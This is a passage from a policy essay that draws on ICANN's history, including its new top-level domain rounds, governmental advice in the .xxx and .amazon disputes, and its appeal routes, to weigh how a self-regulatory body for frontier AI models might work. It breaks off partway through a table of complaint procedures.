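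The proposal combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that oversees the electricity grid to propose a standard on a specific matter, but it can't impose consequences if the response is poor. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over, Thomas would limit the subjects it can address, require public comment on its requests, make it give reasons and let courts review disputes.

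The threat works only if the supervisor can act quickly. Suppose that the industry's own rule would cost developers $a$ a month and the supervisor's stricter one $b$ a month, and that the supervisor's rule would arrive $m$ months after the deadline. If either rule becomes obsolete $T$ months after the deadline, developers save money by missing it whenever

$$b(T-m) < aT.$$

If the supervisor's rule costs 50% more and rules last a year, stalling saves money when the supervisor needs more than four months. If rules last only six months, the threshold falls to two months. Stalling is therefore more attractive when technology moves fast and rules go out of date sooner. Thomas's safeguards also make it more attractive, because comments and court cases increase $m$, the time the supervisor needs. The supervisor could solve most of this problem by preparing a fallback rule before the deadline, to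 take effect that day.

ICANN's work on WHOIS also suggests that an AI rule should have two deadlines, one for the SRO to propose it and one for developers to comply. The WHOIS team finished its recommendations in time because the temporary rule was about to expire. An interim policy then removed that pressure, and implementation took six years. The case for a second deadline is fairly good because the same organisation worked faster with a deadline than without one on the same subject, although the later work was also more complicated. The compliance deadline would be unnecessary if AI bodies regularly put their rules into force within a few months of approving them.

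### Openness when the evidence is secret

ICANN's process is slow but unusually open, and anyone with enough patience can find out who argued for what. ICANN's *2026-10-05 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026), the page for a working group call on 5 October, has sections for attendance, an audio recording, and a video recording with a rough transcript and the chat. The group's mailing list is public, and the bylaws require a web page that tracks each policy from suggestion to final decision.

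ICANN discloses less about how well individual companies behave. In 2023 its board rejected a security review's recommendation to publish reports naming the registries and registrars whose domains contribute most to abuse. Its breach notices give more detail. In one of its notices to Trustname, Hedlund (2026) wrote that a malicious domain was still active three days after the company said it had taken new steps to work faster. The notice didn't name the domain, but readers could judge whether the company had acted promptly.

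AI regulators could copy that approach by publishing what a developer did and when, without the details that would help an attacker. But they would keep far more secret than ICANN does. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator would produce such findings regularly, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. Developers would also want to keep results from rivals. They now decide for each release whether outsiders may test it, and the testers work under non-disclosure agreements.

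Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities only for people with security clearances. They want the levels in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more information without a set limit.

An AI body could still keep most of ICANN's procedural openness. It could publish its draft rules, the comments, the votes and the reasons for its decisions. It could also report how many models it tested, how many failed and how long each review took. Public comment would lose much of its value, though, because outsiders can't judge whether a threshold for biological risk is too high without seeing the results behind it. Experts from outside industry with security clearances could partly make up for this, but Thomas notes that foreign nationals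 can't get the clearances, which would exclude many of the people best able to help.

An AI body will therefore probably be open about its procedures but secretive about its evidence. This prediction is fairly safe, because some of the secrecy is necessary and developers benefit from the rest. The prediction would be wrong if such a body routinely published failed tests with the developers' names.

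### Rules for tests that don't work well yet

Even full disclosure would not make the tests reliable. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version of a model may not hold after an update. ICANN's experts still argue about how to count malicious domain names, which are much simpler to examine than AI models.

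Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's testing and monitoring process instead of a single set of scores, and state openly that early results are provisional. ICANN's abuse rules are similarly flexible. They require "prompt" action without giving a number of hours, and that requirement was enough for ICANN to end Trustname's contract. An AI rule could likewise require developers to use the best current tests, and the regulator's staff could update the list of those tests every few months.

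The list would then matter more than the rule, and the staff would be making policy without the comments and votes that the rule went through. A short comment period for each change to the list, with written reasons and a quick appeal to the board, would restore some of that scrutiny but add a few weeks.

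## Approving applicants: the rounds for new top-level domains

ICANN also decides individual cases, most importantly who may run a new top-level domain. These decisions are its closest equivalent to licensing, because a private body examines each applicant and decides whether the applicant's product may launch. ICANN approved seven domains this way in 2000 and more than a thousand after 2012, and it is now evaluating another 1,610 applications.

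### Seven domains in 2000

In 2000, ICANN charged a nonrefundable $50,000 per application, and more than 40 applicants paid. The board heard them all on one day in Los Angeles, gave each three minutes, and chose seven domains, including .biz, .info and .museum.

In *ICANN Governance*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Froomkin (2001) argued that ICANN's caution about adding top-level domains had "no technical basis". The root zone held fewer than 300 domains, and people had successfully loaded the .com file, with about sixteen million names, as a root zone. ICANN called the round a "proof of concept" without explaining what would count as proof. Froomkin thought the real reason for the caution was trademark owners' fear of new domains, but conceded that the deadlock over new domains was older than ICANN.

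The choices were worse than the limit. Staff had studied their favourites more closely, so directors who asked about other proposals sometimes found no analysis. The board turned down .union after a director who was supposed to be sitting out the decision speculated that the labour organisations behind it were undemocratic, and those organisations had no chance to reply. It turned down .iii because someone found the name hard to pronounce, although nobody had mentioned pronunciation as a criterion.

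Froomkin proposed instead that ICANN publish a minimum standard of competence, accept everyone who met it, and use a neutral method to choose between applicants who wanted the same name. An AI body that approves models without precise written criteria will probably repeat ICANN's mistakes of 2000 by favouring familiar companies and finding reasons afterwards. One hurried round is modest evidence for this prediction, and a body that treated unknown and famous developers alike without such criteria would count against it. The classified benchmarks under the June executive order create a similar risk. The test questions should be secret because developers could train their models on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the kinds of test or the pass marks.

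### The 2012 round, step by step

The GNSO began work on a general policy in December 2005 and finished it in October 2007. It recommended that applicants see the criteria before applying, and that ICANN should not normally add more afterwards. The board adopted the policy in June 2008. It took three more years to turn it into an Applicant Guidebook, which the board approved at the June 2011 meeting after which its chairman left for the industry. ICANN's *Program Implementation Review* (2015) gives most of the details of what followed:

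1. **Application.** From 12 January 2012, an applicant could open an account, pay $5,000, answer 50 questions and pay another $180,000. ICANN had planned for about 500 applications and received 1,930.
2. **Publication.** On 13 June ICANN published the names and the public parts of the applications. Anyone could comment, and governments could send early warnings.
3. **Evaluation.** Some panels checked the name, for example for similarity to other names. Others checked the applicant's finances, technology and background. They could finish at most 100 applications a week, and the first results came out on 22 March 2013.
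4. **Objections.** People with a direct interest could ask outside experts to block an application on four grounds: confusion with another name, legal rights, the public interest, or opposition from the community that the name referred to.
5. **Contests.** There were 234 groups of applications for identical or confusingly similar names. A recognised community had priority. Otherwise, the rivals settled privately or went to an ICANN auction.
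6. **Contract and testing.** The winner signed a registry agreement and passed a technical test.
7. **Launch.** ICANN had the domain added to the root zone. The first launches came in October 2013.

Nearly eight years passed between the start of policy work and the first launch. The guidebook's estimate for a simple application was nine months, but the quickest took almost 17 months from the close of the application window.

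ICANN's *Current Statistics* show how the applications had ended by 30 September 2025:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1,241 | 64.3% |
| Withdrawn | 646 | 33.5% |
| Refused | 39 | 2.0% |
| Still in progress | 4 | 0.2% |

Most of the withdrawals came from contests. In February 2013, 751 applications were competing in 232 groups, so at least 519 had to lose. At most 1,411 applications could therefore have succeeded, and 88% of that number did. Applicants who expected a refusal could also withdraw and get part of their fee back, so the figure of 39 understates how often ICANN's process stopped an applicant.

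A developer whose model is failing an AI body's tests would have the same reason to withdraw it quietly. If the body published only its refusals, outsiders would miss many of the most informative cases, so it should also report each withdrawal and the stage at which it happened. The prediction that developers will withdraw quietly is fairly safe because the incentive is so general, but it would be wrong if they usually stayed for the formal verdict.

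### A leak and a lottery

The application window was supposed to close on 12 April 2012. Hours before the deadline, ICANN took its online system down because a bug had let some applicants see the names of other applicants' files. A file name could reveal which domain a rival wanted, the most valuable secret in the process. The window closed 48 days late. In its account of the window, ICANN describes the episode as "unanticipated unavailability". ICANN made a smaller mistake on the day it published the applications, when it revealed the postal addresses of some applicants' contacts.

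An AI body would receive much more dangerous secrets than ICANN did, such as the results of tests for biological risk. Leaks happen everywhere, so ICANN's record adds little to the general case for good security. But it shows that an organisation can spend years on its criteria and still neglect the software that receives applications.

ICANN also had to decide which applications to process first, since it had received almost four times as many as it had planned for. It invented a contest called "digital archery", in which applicants picked a moment and tried to click a button as close to it as possible. The contest opened on 8 June 2012. Applicants reported erratic results, and ICANN suspended the contest on 23 June, when about a fifth of the applications had a score. In December it held a draw instead, and gave the money from ticket sales to charity to comply with California law. The evaluators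 had been working in random order since June, so they had to reorder their work to match the draw.

An AI safety body would have fewer applicants than ICANN, but each would apply repeatedly. If six developers each released a model every two months and each review took a month, there would be 36 reviews a year, with about three under way at any time. That seems manageable unless updates also need approval, which could multiply the number. A few weeks' head start can be worth a lot to a developer, so the body should decide how to order reviews before a queue forms.

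### Experts who disagreed

ICANN's similarity panel considered only two pairs of different names confusing: .hotels with .hoteis, and .unicorn with .unicom. It accepted singulars alongside plurals, and both .photo and .photos later launched.

Objections went to other experts, at outside bodies that ICANN lists by kind of objection in a paper for a review team. A single arbitration centre handled all claims of confusion between names. Verisign filed such claims against three rival applications for .cam, which it considered too close to .com. Two experts rejected the objection and a third upheld it. The names and the rules were the same, but the experts had read different submissions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

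The guidebook did not provide for appeals. ICANN eventually created a special review for two of the disputed rulings, and in 2015 a new panel reversed the decision against .cam. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN lists the ways the new gTLD program sucked*, ICANN suggested in its review of the round that there should perhaps be a right to appeal inconsistent rulings.

Licensed assessors of AI models would disagree too, and developers, unlike ICANN's applicants, might be able to choose among them. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that could try five assessors in turn would get a pass from at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. If the rules required both of two assigned assessors to pass the model, the chance would fall to $0.1^2 = 1\%$. Real assessors would share tests and blind spots, so shopping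 around would be less dangerous, and a second opinion less useful, than in this example.

There is strong reason to expect assessors of AI models to disagree. ICANN's experts couldn't agree on whether two three-letter words look alike, and judging an AI model is much harder. A regulator could measure how often assessors disagree by occasionally giving two of them the same model without telling either about the other. If they nearly always agreed, this worry would be exaggerated.

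A panel scored community applications on four criteria, each worth up to four points, and an applicant needed 14 of the 16 points to get priority over its rivals. Only five of the round's 84 community applications reached that score, according to *12 out of 16* (Nemethi, 2025). The applicant for .gay had wide support from gay organisations but scored 10. It received no points for the match between name and community, partly because its definition of the community included transgender people and supportive allies. The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp took its low scores to arbitration.

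A numerical score can make a judgement look more precise than it is. ICANN's pass mark was so high that the disputed reading of one word could decide the result. An AI body that adds up scores for different risks should expect similar disputes over scores near its threshold. It should also not let a good score for cybersecurity offset a bad one for biological weapons.

### Problems that appeared after applicants had paid

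ICANN's guidebook for applicants was detailed, but it didn't prevent a company from reserving a common word for its own use. Amazon applied for .book and L'Oréal for .beauty, each planning to keep every name in the domain for itself. After competitors and governments complained, ICANN told the remaining applicants in 2015 to open their domains to others, wait for a later round or withdraw. This was probably the right policy, but it came three years after they had paid.

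The more dangerous gap involved names that companies already used on private networks. A company might call an internal server "mail.corp". While .corp did not exist publicly, a query for that name that leaked onto the public internet reached a root server and returned an error. If ICANN launched .corp, the same query could connect an employee's computer to a stranger's, which might then receive the employee's password. ICANN's security advisers had warned about such queries in 2010, but ICANN had no plan for them when it began accepting applications.

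ICANN put most new domains through a 90-day trial in which every name in the domain pointed to a special address, so that systems relying on a private name would fail visibly before anyone could buy the public version. It judged .corp, .home and .mail too risky even for this trial. In 2018 it permanently ended the applications for those three domains and offered full refunds.

AI developers could use a similar trial, releasing a model to a limited group before everyone gets access. This would reveal accidental failures better than deliberate misuse, because criminals could wait for the full release.

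These episodes are mixed evidence on whether a body feels pressure to approve applicants who have paid. ICANN eventually refused .corp, but it took nearly six years, and having collected $357 million, it could easily afford to refund a few applicants. The pressure would be greater in AI, because a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it submits a finished model, and no regulator could refund that. Reviewing the safety plan before training starts would help, because a refusal would then cost the developer much less. If a regulator regularly blocked finished models, that would show the worry is overstated.

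ICANN could also afford to be generous in a way that an AI body can't. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant is dangerous, $H$ the harm from approving a dangerous one, and $D$ the loss from refusing a safe one. Refusal is the better choice on average when $pH > (1-p)D$, or

$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

If approving a dangerous model would do as much harm as refusing a safe one, an AI safety body should refuse only when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If approving a dangerous model would do 999 times as much harm, the body should refuse once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. The operator of a badly run domain can cheat its customers, but ICANN can bring in an emergency operator or remove the domain from the root. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. To approve applicants at a rate like ICANN's 88%, an AI safety body would therefore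 need much better evidence of safety than ICANN needed for domain names.

### Fees and auctions

The $357 million in fees was about twice ICANN's yearly operating budget at the time. ICANN set the fee to recover its costs, but nobody knew what those would be. About $60,000 of each $185,000 fee was for costs that were hard to predict, including lawsuits, which came to roughly $116 million across 1,930 applications. CircleID's commentary *ICANNs Uncertain State 2014* (2014) expressed concern that an organisation able to raise so much without asking any government might escape accountability.

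ICANN's auctions raised more than $230 million, including $135 million from the disputed sale of .web. ICANN kept this money separate from its operating budget. It later moved $36 million into its reserve and used some of the rest to start a grant programme. But only 16 of the 234 contests ended in an ICANN auction. In many others, the rivals held a private auction and the losers shared the winner's payment, so a company could profit by applying for a popular name and losing. Top Level Domain Holdings, the company that had hired ICANN's former chairman, filed 68 applications, according to ICANNWiki's *New gTLD Stats*. It later earned millions of dollars from auctions it lost.

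The lesson from ICANN's fees applies to AI, but its auctions don't, because two developers can both launch a model. ICANN collects a fixed annual fee for every domain it approves, but not for those it refuses. An AI body should charge for the work of reviewing a model, whatever the result, and keep any surplus in an account that its managers can't spend on themselves. ICANN's separate funds are a good precedent, but they haven't removed the suspicion that it likes having more domains.

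### The 2026 round

ICANN opened its next window on 30 April 2026, fourteen years after the previous one. Many of the new rules respond to the trouble in 2012:

| Problem in 2012 | Rule for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators examined the same technical providers for many different applicants | ICANN evaluates each provider once, in a separate programme |
| Similar names received inconsistent treatment | Anyone can report singular and plural pairs; panels follow published guides |
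| Applicants profited from losing private auctions | Applicants may not pay rivals to withdraw, but could name a replacement domain in advance |
| Few communities won priority | The pass mark is 12 of 16 points |
| Companies reserved common words for themselves | ICANN doesn't accept such applications |
| ICANN dealt with private network names late | Every name gets an initial check for clashes |

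Some of these changes may help less than they appear to. Guillon (2026) reports in *New gTLDs* that the World Intellectual Property Organization now handles all objections based on confusion or legal rights. But a single provider also handled all the confusion cases in 2012, and its experts still contradicted one another over .cam. The published guides and a new quality-control contractor seem more likely to help. The ban on private payments removes an incentive to file speculative applications, but Domain Incite points out that it also sends more contests to auctions whose proceeds go to ICANN.

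ICANN published the main guidebook in December 2025, well before applications opened. But according to its *2026 Round News*, it did not release an updated guide for scoring communities until 24 June 2026, or the similarity guidelines until 30 July, 13 days before the application window closed. Applicants had been able to read a draft of the similarity guidelines since November, so this was much better than in 2000, when the board made up some of its criteria while choosing among applicants, but it still fell short of ICANN's own principle. An AI body will also be tempted to publish general rules on time and leave the decisive details until later.

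Companies submitted 1,663 applications at a base fee of $227,000 each and paid for 1,616 of them (CaptainDNS, *New gTLD 2026*, 2026), which would come to about $367 million before discounts and refunds. Fifty-six organisations qualified for discounts of up to 85% (Murphy, *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees*, 2026), but Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean together supplied only 27 of the 1,610 confirmed applications.

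The replacement option worked fairly well. By 17 November, 152 applicants had switched to their second choice, which cut the number of applications in contests from 885 to 709, according to CircleID. ICANN has begun checking the names, and objections are open until 16 March 2027. It has not yet set dates for resolving contests or for the draw that will decide the processing order. No domain from this round has launched.

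### Who should run .agent

On publication day, .agent had 13 applicants, more than any other proposed domain. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* lists OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company among them. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, wants .agent to go to the Agent Community Foundation, a non-profit she advises. She says she has no financial interest in the foundation.

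AI agents can negotiate and act for people, but nobody can punish software, so Dyson argues that someone who can be punished must answer for each agent. A registry could require that person or company to identify itself, and Dyson would also require it to have liability insurance before registering a .agent name. She doesn't want companies that profit from agents to write these rules. She has reservations about ICANN as a model for AI governance, because it is "pretty laissez-faire" and leaves most such conditions to the registries.

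*We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026), by the foundation's founder, says the foundation has offered its main promises as contract terms. If ICANN accepts them, its compliance staff could enforce them even if another company later took over the technical work. The foundation can't afford to outbid OpenAI or Google, so it probably needs the 12 points for community priority. It has nearly 30,000 members, but membership is free, and ICANN's 2000 election showed how quickly free registrations can multiply. The evaluators will have to decide whether people who build and use AI agents are a community or have only joined a mailing list.

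The larger weakness is that nobody needs a .agent name to run an agent. A fraudster could use a .com address or no domain at all, and losing a name wouldn't switch the agent off. The registry would mainly help honest operators prove who they are. It could become an effective control if banks and large websites refused to deal with unregistered agents, but the power would then come from those companies, not ICANN.

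## Governments as advisers inside ICANN

Governments don't vote on who gets a new top-level domain, but their objections have held up two well-known applications for more than five years each. ICANN's founders intended governments to have little influence. The articles of incorporation give governments no specific role and list "lessening the burdens of government" among the corporation's purposes, as Kleinwächter points out in *From Self-Governance to Public-Private Partnership*. The bylaws let governments give advice through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and that advice has become more influential since.

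### How advice is made and rejected

Any national government can join GAC, and its representative must be a public official. International organisations can take part but not vote. The committee's *Operating Principles* (ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, 2025) define consensus as general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection", so silence counts as agreement and one government can prevent consensus by objecting. The chair then passes the full range of views to the board, which can set them aside more easily than consensus advice.

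If the board wants to act against the committee's consensus advice, it has to explain why and try in good faith to find a solution with the committee. If they can't find one, the board can act against the advice, giving its final reasons.

Until 2016 a simple majority of the board could reject GAC advice, according to CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014), a commentary by a company that was in a dispute with ICANN over .africa. In 2014 ICANN proposed raising the threshold to two-thirds. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, warned that GAC might change its rules to decide by majority vote, and that authoritarian states could then pass advice that the board couldn't overturn.

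The compromise, in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), set the threshold at 60% and applied it only to advice that no government had formally opposed. If all sixteen directors vote, a simple majority is nine, 60% is ten and two-thirds is eleven, so the reform raised the threshold by one vote. The condition about objections matters more, because GAC can still change its own principles by a simple majority of the members present, but majority advice would not get the special treatment. The new bylaws also require GAC to give a reason for its advice.

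Besides the vote itself, rejecting governments' advice can bring delay, repeated explanations, diplomatic friction and the risk that governments will pursue the same aim through national law, according to BTW Media. Directors may give way before a vote to avoid all this.

### The fight over .xxx

In March 2004, ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a voluntary domain for pornographic websites. ICM argued that the label would help people avoid such sites and help customers find reputable ones. It applied under the rules for "sponsored" domains, which had to serve a clearly defined community that supported the plan. The later arbitration ruling, which ICANN (2016) filed as evidence in another case, gives a detailed history.

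Evaluators thought ICM failed the community test because nobody could say exactly who belonged to the adult entertainment community. The board decided to judge the application itself. In April 2005 the GAC's chairman told ICANN that no member had expressed reservations about any of the applications in that round. On 1 June the board voted six to three, with two abstentions, to negotiate a contract with ICM.

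Governments objected only after that vote. At the GAC's July meeting in Luxembourg, Denmark said ICANN should have presented .xxx to the committee as a public policy issue, and Brazil worried that people would assume governments had approved it. The American representative replied that the committee had had several chances to raise questions.

The United States changed its position within a month. On 11 August Michael Gallagher, then head of NTIA, wrote to ICANN that the Commerce Department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails from people worried about pornography and opposed to .xxx, and asked for more time before any decision. Conservative religious groups had organised the protest, and thousands of the emails were identical. Documents ICM obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that officials who dealt with the internet had earlier seemed to favour the domain. They also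 contain signs that the department might have kept .xxx out of the root if ICANN had approved it.

ICANN put off its vote. "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't," said Vint Cerf, its chairman. A UN summit on the internet was three months away, and giving in would have made ICANN look obedient to the US government.

In March 2006 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) listed what some of its members wanted from the proposed .xxx domain, including limits on access to illegal content, protection for vulnerable people and enforceable contract terms. It also said that several members were "emphatically opposed" to the domain on public policy grounds, but didn't say what those grounds were. ICM, the company applying to run .xxx, added independent monitors and other safeguards to its proposed contract with ICANN. Canada then warned that the contract could draw ICANN into overseeing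 content.

On 30 March 2007 the board rejected ICM's application by nine votes to five, with one abstention. It cited weak community support, GAC's concerns and the danger of having to police content. The promises that governments had demanded from ICM thus became a reason to refuse it. Susan Crawford, a director who voted against the rejection, said that ICANN should "resist efforts by governments to veto what it does".

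ICM took the case to an Independent Review Process, the first to end in a ruling. On 19 February 2010 the panel found, by two to one, that the board had accepted in June 2005 that ICM met the community test, and that reopening the question broke ICANN's commitment to apply its policies neutrally. The panel thought governments had been very influential but could not tell whether they had been decisive. It believed the directors who said they had not voted under pressure. The ruling was only advisory, but in June 2010 the board accepted some of its findings in *Consideration of Independent Review Panel's Declaration* (2010). The board approved .xxx in March 2011, although governments still opposed it.

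Governments did protect a public interest in part of this dispute. It was reasonable to ask that a company's promises about child safety be enforceable, and they gave that reason openly. The outright opposition is harder to defend, because it came late, several governments never explained it, and pornography was already available all over .com. The main reason in the American letter was the number of complaints, which is evidence of public feeling but not of harm.

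### The fight over .amazon

The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents in April 2012. ICANN's evaluators gave the .amazon application 41 out of 41 points and confirmed that the name was not on the lists of place names that require a government's permission. The rest of this account up to 2017 comes from the arbitration ruling, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017).

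1. In November 2012 Brazil and Peru issued an "early warning". They wrote that a private .amazon would prevent future use of the domain to protect the Amazon region and its people, that it matched part of the name of a treaty organisation, and that governments in the region did not support it.
2. In July 2013 GAC discussed the case in Durban. Peru's representative wrongly said that the name was on ICANN's list. Amazon had asked to give the committee written material, and the chair had refused. About eighteen delegates expressed support for Brazil and Peru. The chair asked whether anyone objected to a consensus against the applications, saw nobody, and declared it decided.
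3. GAC advised the board to reject all three names and gave no reasons.
4. A board committee hired a French law professor, who concluded that neither country had a legal right to the name. The professor added that Amazon's trademarks didn't entitle it to the domain either. Another expert, in a separate objection process, found no sign of material harm to the region's people, since Amazon had used the name there for nearly two decades.
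5. On 14 May 2014 the committee rejected the applications anyway, relying mainly on GAC's advice.

The United States had made this consensus possible by announcing before Durban that it would stay neutral. American support for Amazon would have been enough to block the consensus.

At the arbitration hearing, Akram Atallah, a senior ICANN executive, testified that consensus advice set a bar "too high for the Board to say no" because the board lacked the expertise to second-guess governments on the public interest. The panel ruled for Amazon on 10 July 2017. The board had to explain its decision and find a well-founded public policy reason for itself, even though GAC did not then have to give reasons for its advice. Instead, the board deferred completely to GAC, which gave governments a veto that ICANN's rules didn't contain.

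The panel's majority also held that GAC had treated Amazon unfairly by refusing its documents. The third panellist, Howard Matz, agreed that Amazon should win but called this finding "at odds with reality". Amazon had lobbied Germany, Britain, Australia and Luxembourg before GAC gave its advice, and GAC already knew the company's position. Matz's more useful complaint was that Brazil and Peru had relied on general assertions when they could have supplied opinion surveys, statements from indigenous communities or work by scientists.

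The panel could only recommend that the board reconsider. Amazon and the region's eight states held talks but did not reach an agreement. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's own plan, which set aside some culturally important names, and the domains entered the root in 2020.

The .amazon case was much closer to a veto without reasons than .xxx was. Brazil and Peru had a genuine concern, and the names that Amazon set aside show that there was a practical way to address it. But the GAC never explained its advice, and Brazil did not object when a Brazilian oil company applied for .ipiranga, the name of a famous Brazilian waterway. Such cases are rare, though. According to Atallah, the GAC gave advice on fewer than 20 of more than 1,900 applications.

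An AI body would face the same problem when an intelligence agency advises against releasing a model. ICANN's board deferred to governments because it felt less competent than they were, and an AI body's board would know even less about an agency's secret evidence. Security advice would therefore probably work as a veto, regardless of the body's charter. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because an ICANN executive described the board's deference under oath and the reason for it applies more strongly to secret evidence. The prediction would be wrong if such a body regularly asked for the evidence and then approved models over an agency's objection. The body could at least require the agency to give written reasons, in full to governors with security clearances and in summary to the developer.

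### The UN summits and the Ukrainian request

Governments that wanted more than an advisory role took their case to the United Nations. At the first World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003, governments couldn't agree on who should run the internet's core resources. In 2005, a working group offered four options, three of which would have created a new international body.

The second summit, in Tunis that November, left ICANN and American control of the root in place. Governments agreed that countries should not interfere in decisions about another country's domain. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy but make no decisions. The UN renewed the forum in 2010 and 2015 and made it permanent in December 2025, when the General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the summits.

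The forum therefore gained a secure future but no power over ICANN. The UN's new AI dialogue starts from a similar position, and it will probably spend many years in discussion before it binds developers to anything, if it ever does. One precedent is modest evidence for this, and a serious accident could change governments' minds. The summits did influence ICANN indirectly, by giving the United States a reason to worry about how its control looked abroad, which is partly why the .xxx letter was so awkward.

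On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and .su, the old Soviet domain. It also wanted the root servers in Russia shut down. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, argued that Russia was using the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused within days. He said ICANN had no authority to disconnect a country's domain and had a duty to stay neutral and keep the internet working.

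Ukraine sent its request through its GAC representative, but the GAC could not realistically have issued formal advice, because Russia could have blocked consensus with one objection. The refusal also protected ICANN, because removing one country's domain in wartime would have given other governments a strong reason to build an alternative root. Removal would also have cut off many Russians from independent news sites under .ru.

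A US body that certified AI models would find it much harder than ICANN to stay neutral. No government had to approve ICANN's answer to Ukraine, but an American regulator would work under a supervisor whom the president can dismiss. If the US government wanted to cut off a hostile country, the body could object but probably couldn't refuse. This prediction is based more on who would control the body than on ICANN's history.

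### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Export controls forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline in June 2026. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

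The two sides had negotiated, but the public learned little about what the government wanted. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the restrictions came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that the company still didn't know the reason for them. The order of events doesn't prove that the Pentagon's decision led to the restrictions.

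| Case | What governments did | Reasons given | Independent ruling | Time until the company could proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | US letter in August 2005, then GAC statements | Some, mostly late | February 2010 | 5 years 7 months |
| .amazon | GAC advice in July 2013 | None from GAC | July 2017 | 5 years 10 months |
| Fable 5 | Export controls in June 2026 | None that Anthropic knew of | None | At most 3 weeks |

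It took ICM and Amazon years to get a public ruling on what had gone wrong. Anthropic got Fable 5 back within three weeks of its 9 June launch but never got an explanation. Most developers would probably prefer Anthropic's treatment, since a five-year delay would outlast many generations of models. A formal body will therefore draw developers away from private bargaining only if its procedures are fast.

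Such a body could reduce informal pressure in ordinary cases. Officials would see test results before release, so new models would surprise them less often, and a developer could point to its certificate if someone in government objected. Overruling the body would also attract more attention than a private phone call.

But the .xxx dispute shows how easily a government can go around a formal channel. The United States had a seat on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, where its representative had just said that governments had missed their chance to comment. The Commerce Department then wrote directly to ICANN's board. Creating an AI regulator would likewise leave export control laws in force, and an official who believes a model is dangerous will use the quickest tool available.

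The government will most likely take less informal action on routine releases but still bypass the body when a case is urgent or politically sensitive. ICANN's record offers moderate support for this prediction. If an administration strongly disagreed with the body's approval of a model but used only the body's own appeal procedure, that would be good evidence against it.

Congress could narrow the gap without taking away emergency powers. For example, it could make export controls on a certified model lapse after 30 days unless the Commerce Department justifies them to a judge, in private if necessary. It could also require the body to log every request from an official about a particular model. ICM discovered what happened inside the department only because federal law gave it access to the emails.

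### Allied governments and foreign acceptance

Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats for allied governments on a US body. Even a few such seats could decide votes. If three allies joined a board with 12 public and 10 industry governors, as in the model Thomas uses, a majority would be 13 of 25, and industry could win with the three allies and no public governors. Allies that want early access to American models might well vote with industry. Others might be stricter than the Americans.

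Letting foreign officials vote on binding American rules would also strengthen the constitutional objections to a private regulator. An advisory committee is therefore more realistic. It should have to give reasons within a fixed time and be able to send majority advice with dissents attached, because a consensus rule would let one government block advice that the rest support. Secrecy would still limit the committee's value. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence closely with the United States, but many of the countries whose markets matter most to developers lack the same access.

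Giving a foreign government a seat might help persuade it to accept the body's certificates, but it wouldn't be enough. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has no duty to accept an American certificate. The Act lets foreign assessors certify some high-risk AI systems, but only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The EU might use American test results as evidence but still make the final decision itself. China would be very unlikely to accept a body under White House control, and Britain has its own institute for testing models.

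In aviation, countries relied on American safety certificates for decades, then stopped doing so for the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed. China and the EU grounded the model in March 2019, before the American regulator did, and Europe's aviation agency did its own review before letting it fly again. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement similar to an industry-run AI body.

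Close allies will probably accept an AI body's test results first and its final decisions much later, if at all. This prediction is tentative because ICANN never needed foreign governments to recognise its approvals. A new domain works everywhere once it is in the root, unless a country blocks it. The prediction would be wrong if, in the body's first few years, the EU accepted American certificates without doing its own checks.

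Foreign governments will also want to know whether a model will stay available after they approve it. A certificate can't guarantee that while the Commerce Department can force a model offline without explaining why.

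## Appeals against the board and the power to remove it

ICM and Amazon both made ICANN defend its decisions before outside arbitrators, though it took them years. That process is one of three ways to challenge ICANN, and the only one that ICANN's board doesn't run or staff. Since 2016, ICANN's participants have also had the power to remove the board, but they have never used it.

### Three ways to complain

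The current rules are in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023).

| | Reconsideration | Ombudsman | Independent Review Process (IRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Anyone materially affected by what the board or staff did or failed to do | Participants who feel unfairly treated, but not employees or suppliers | Anyone directly harmed by an alleged breach |
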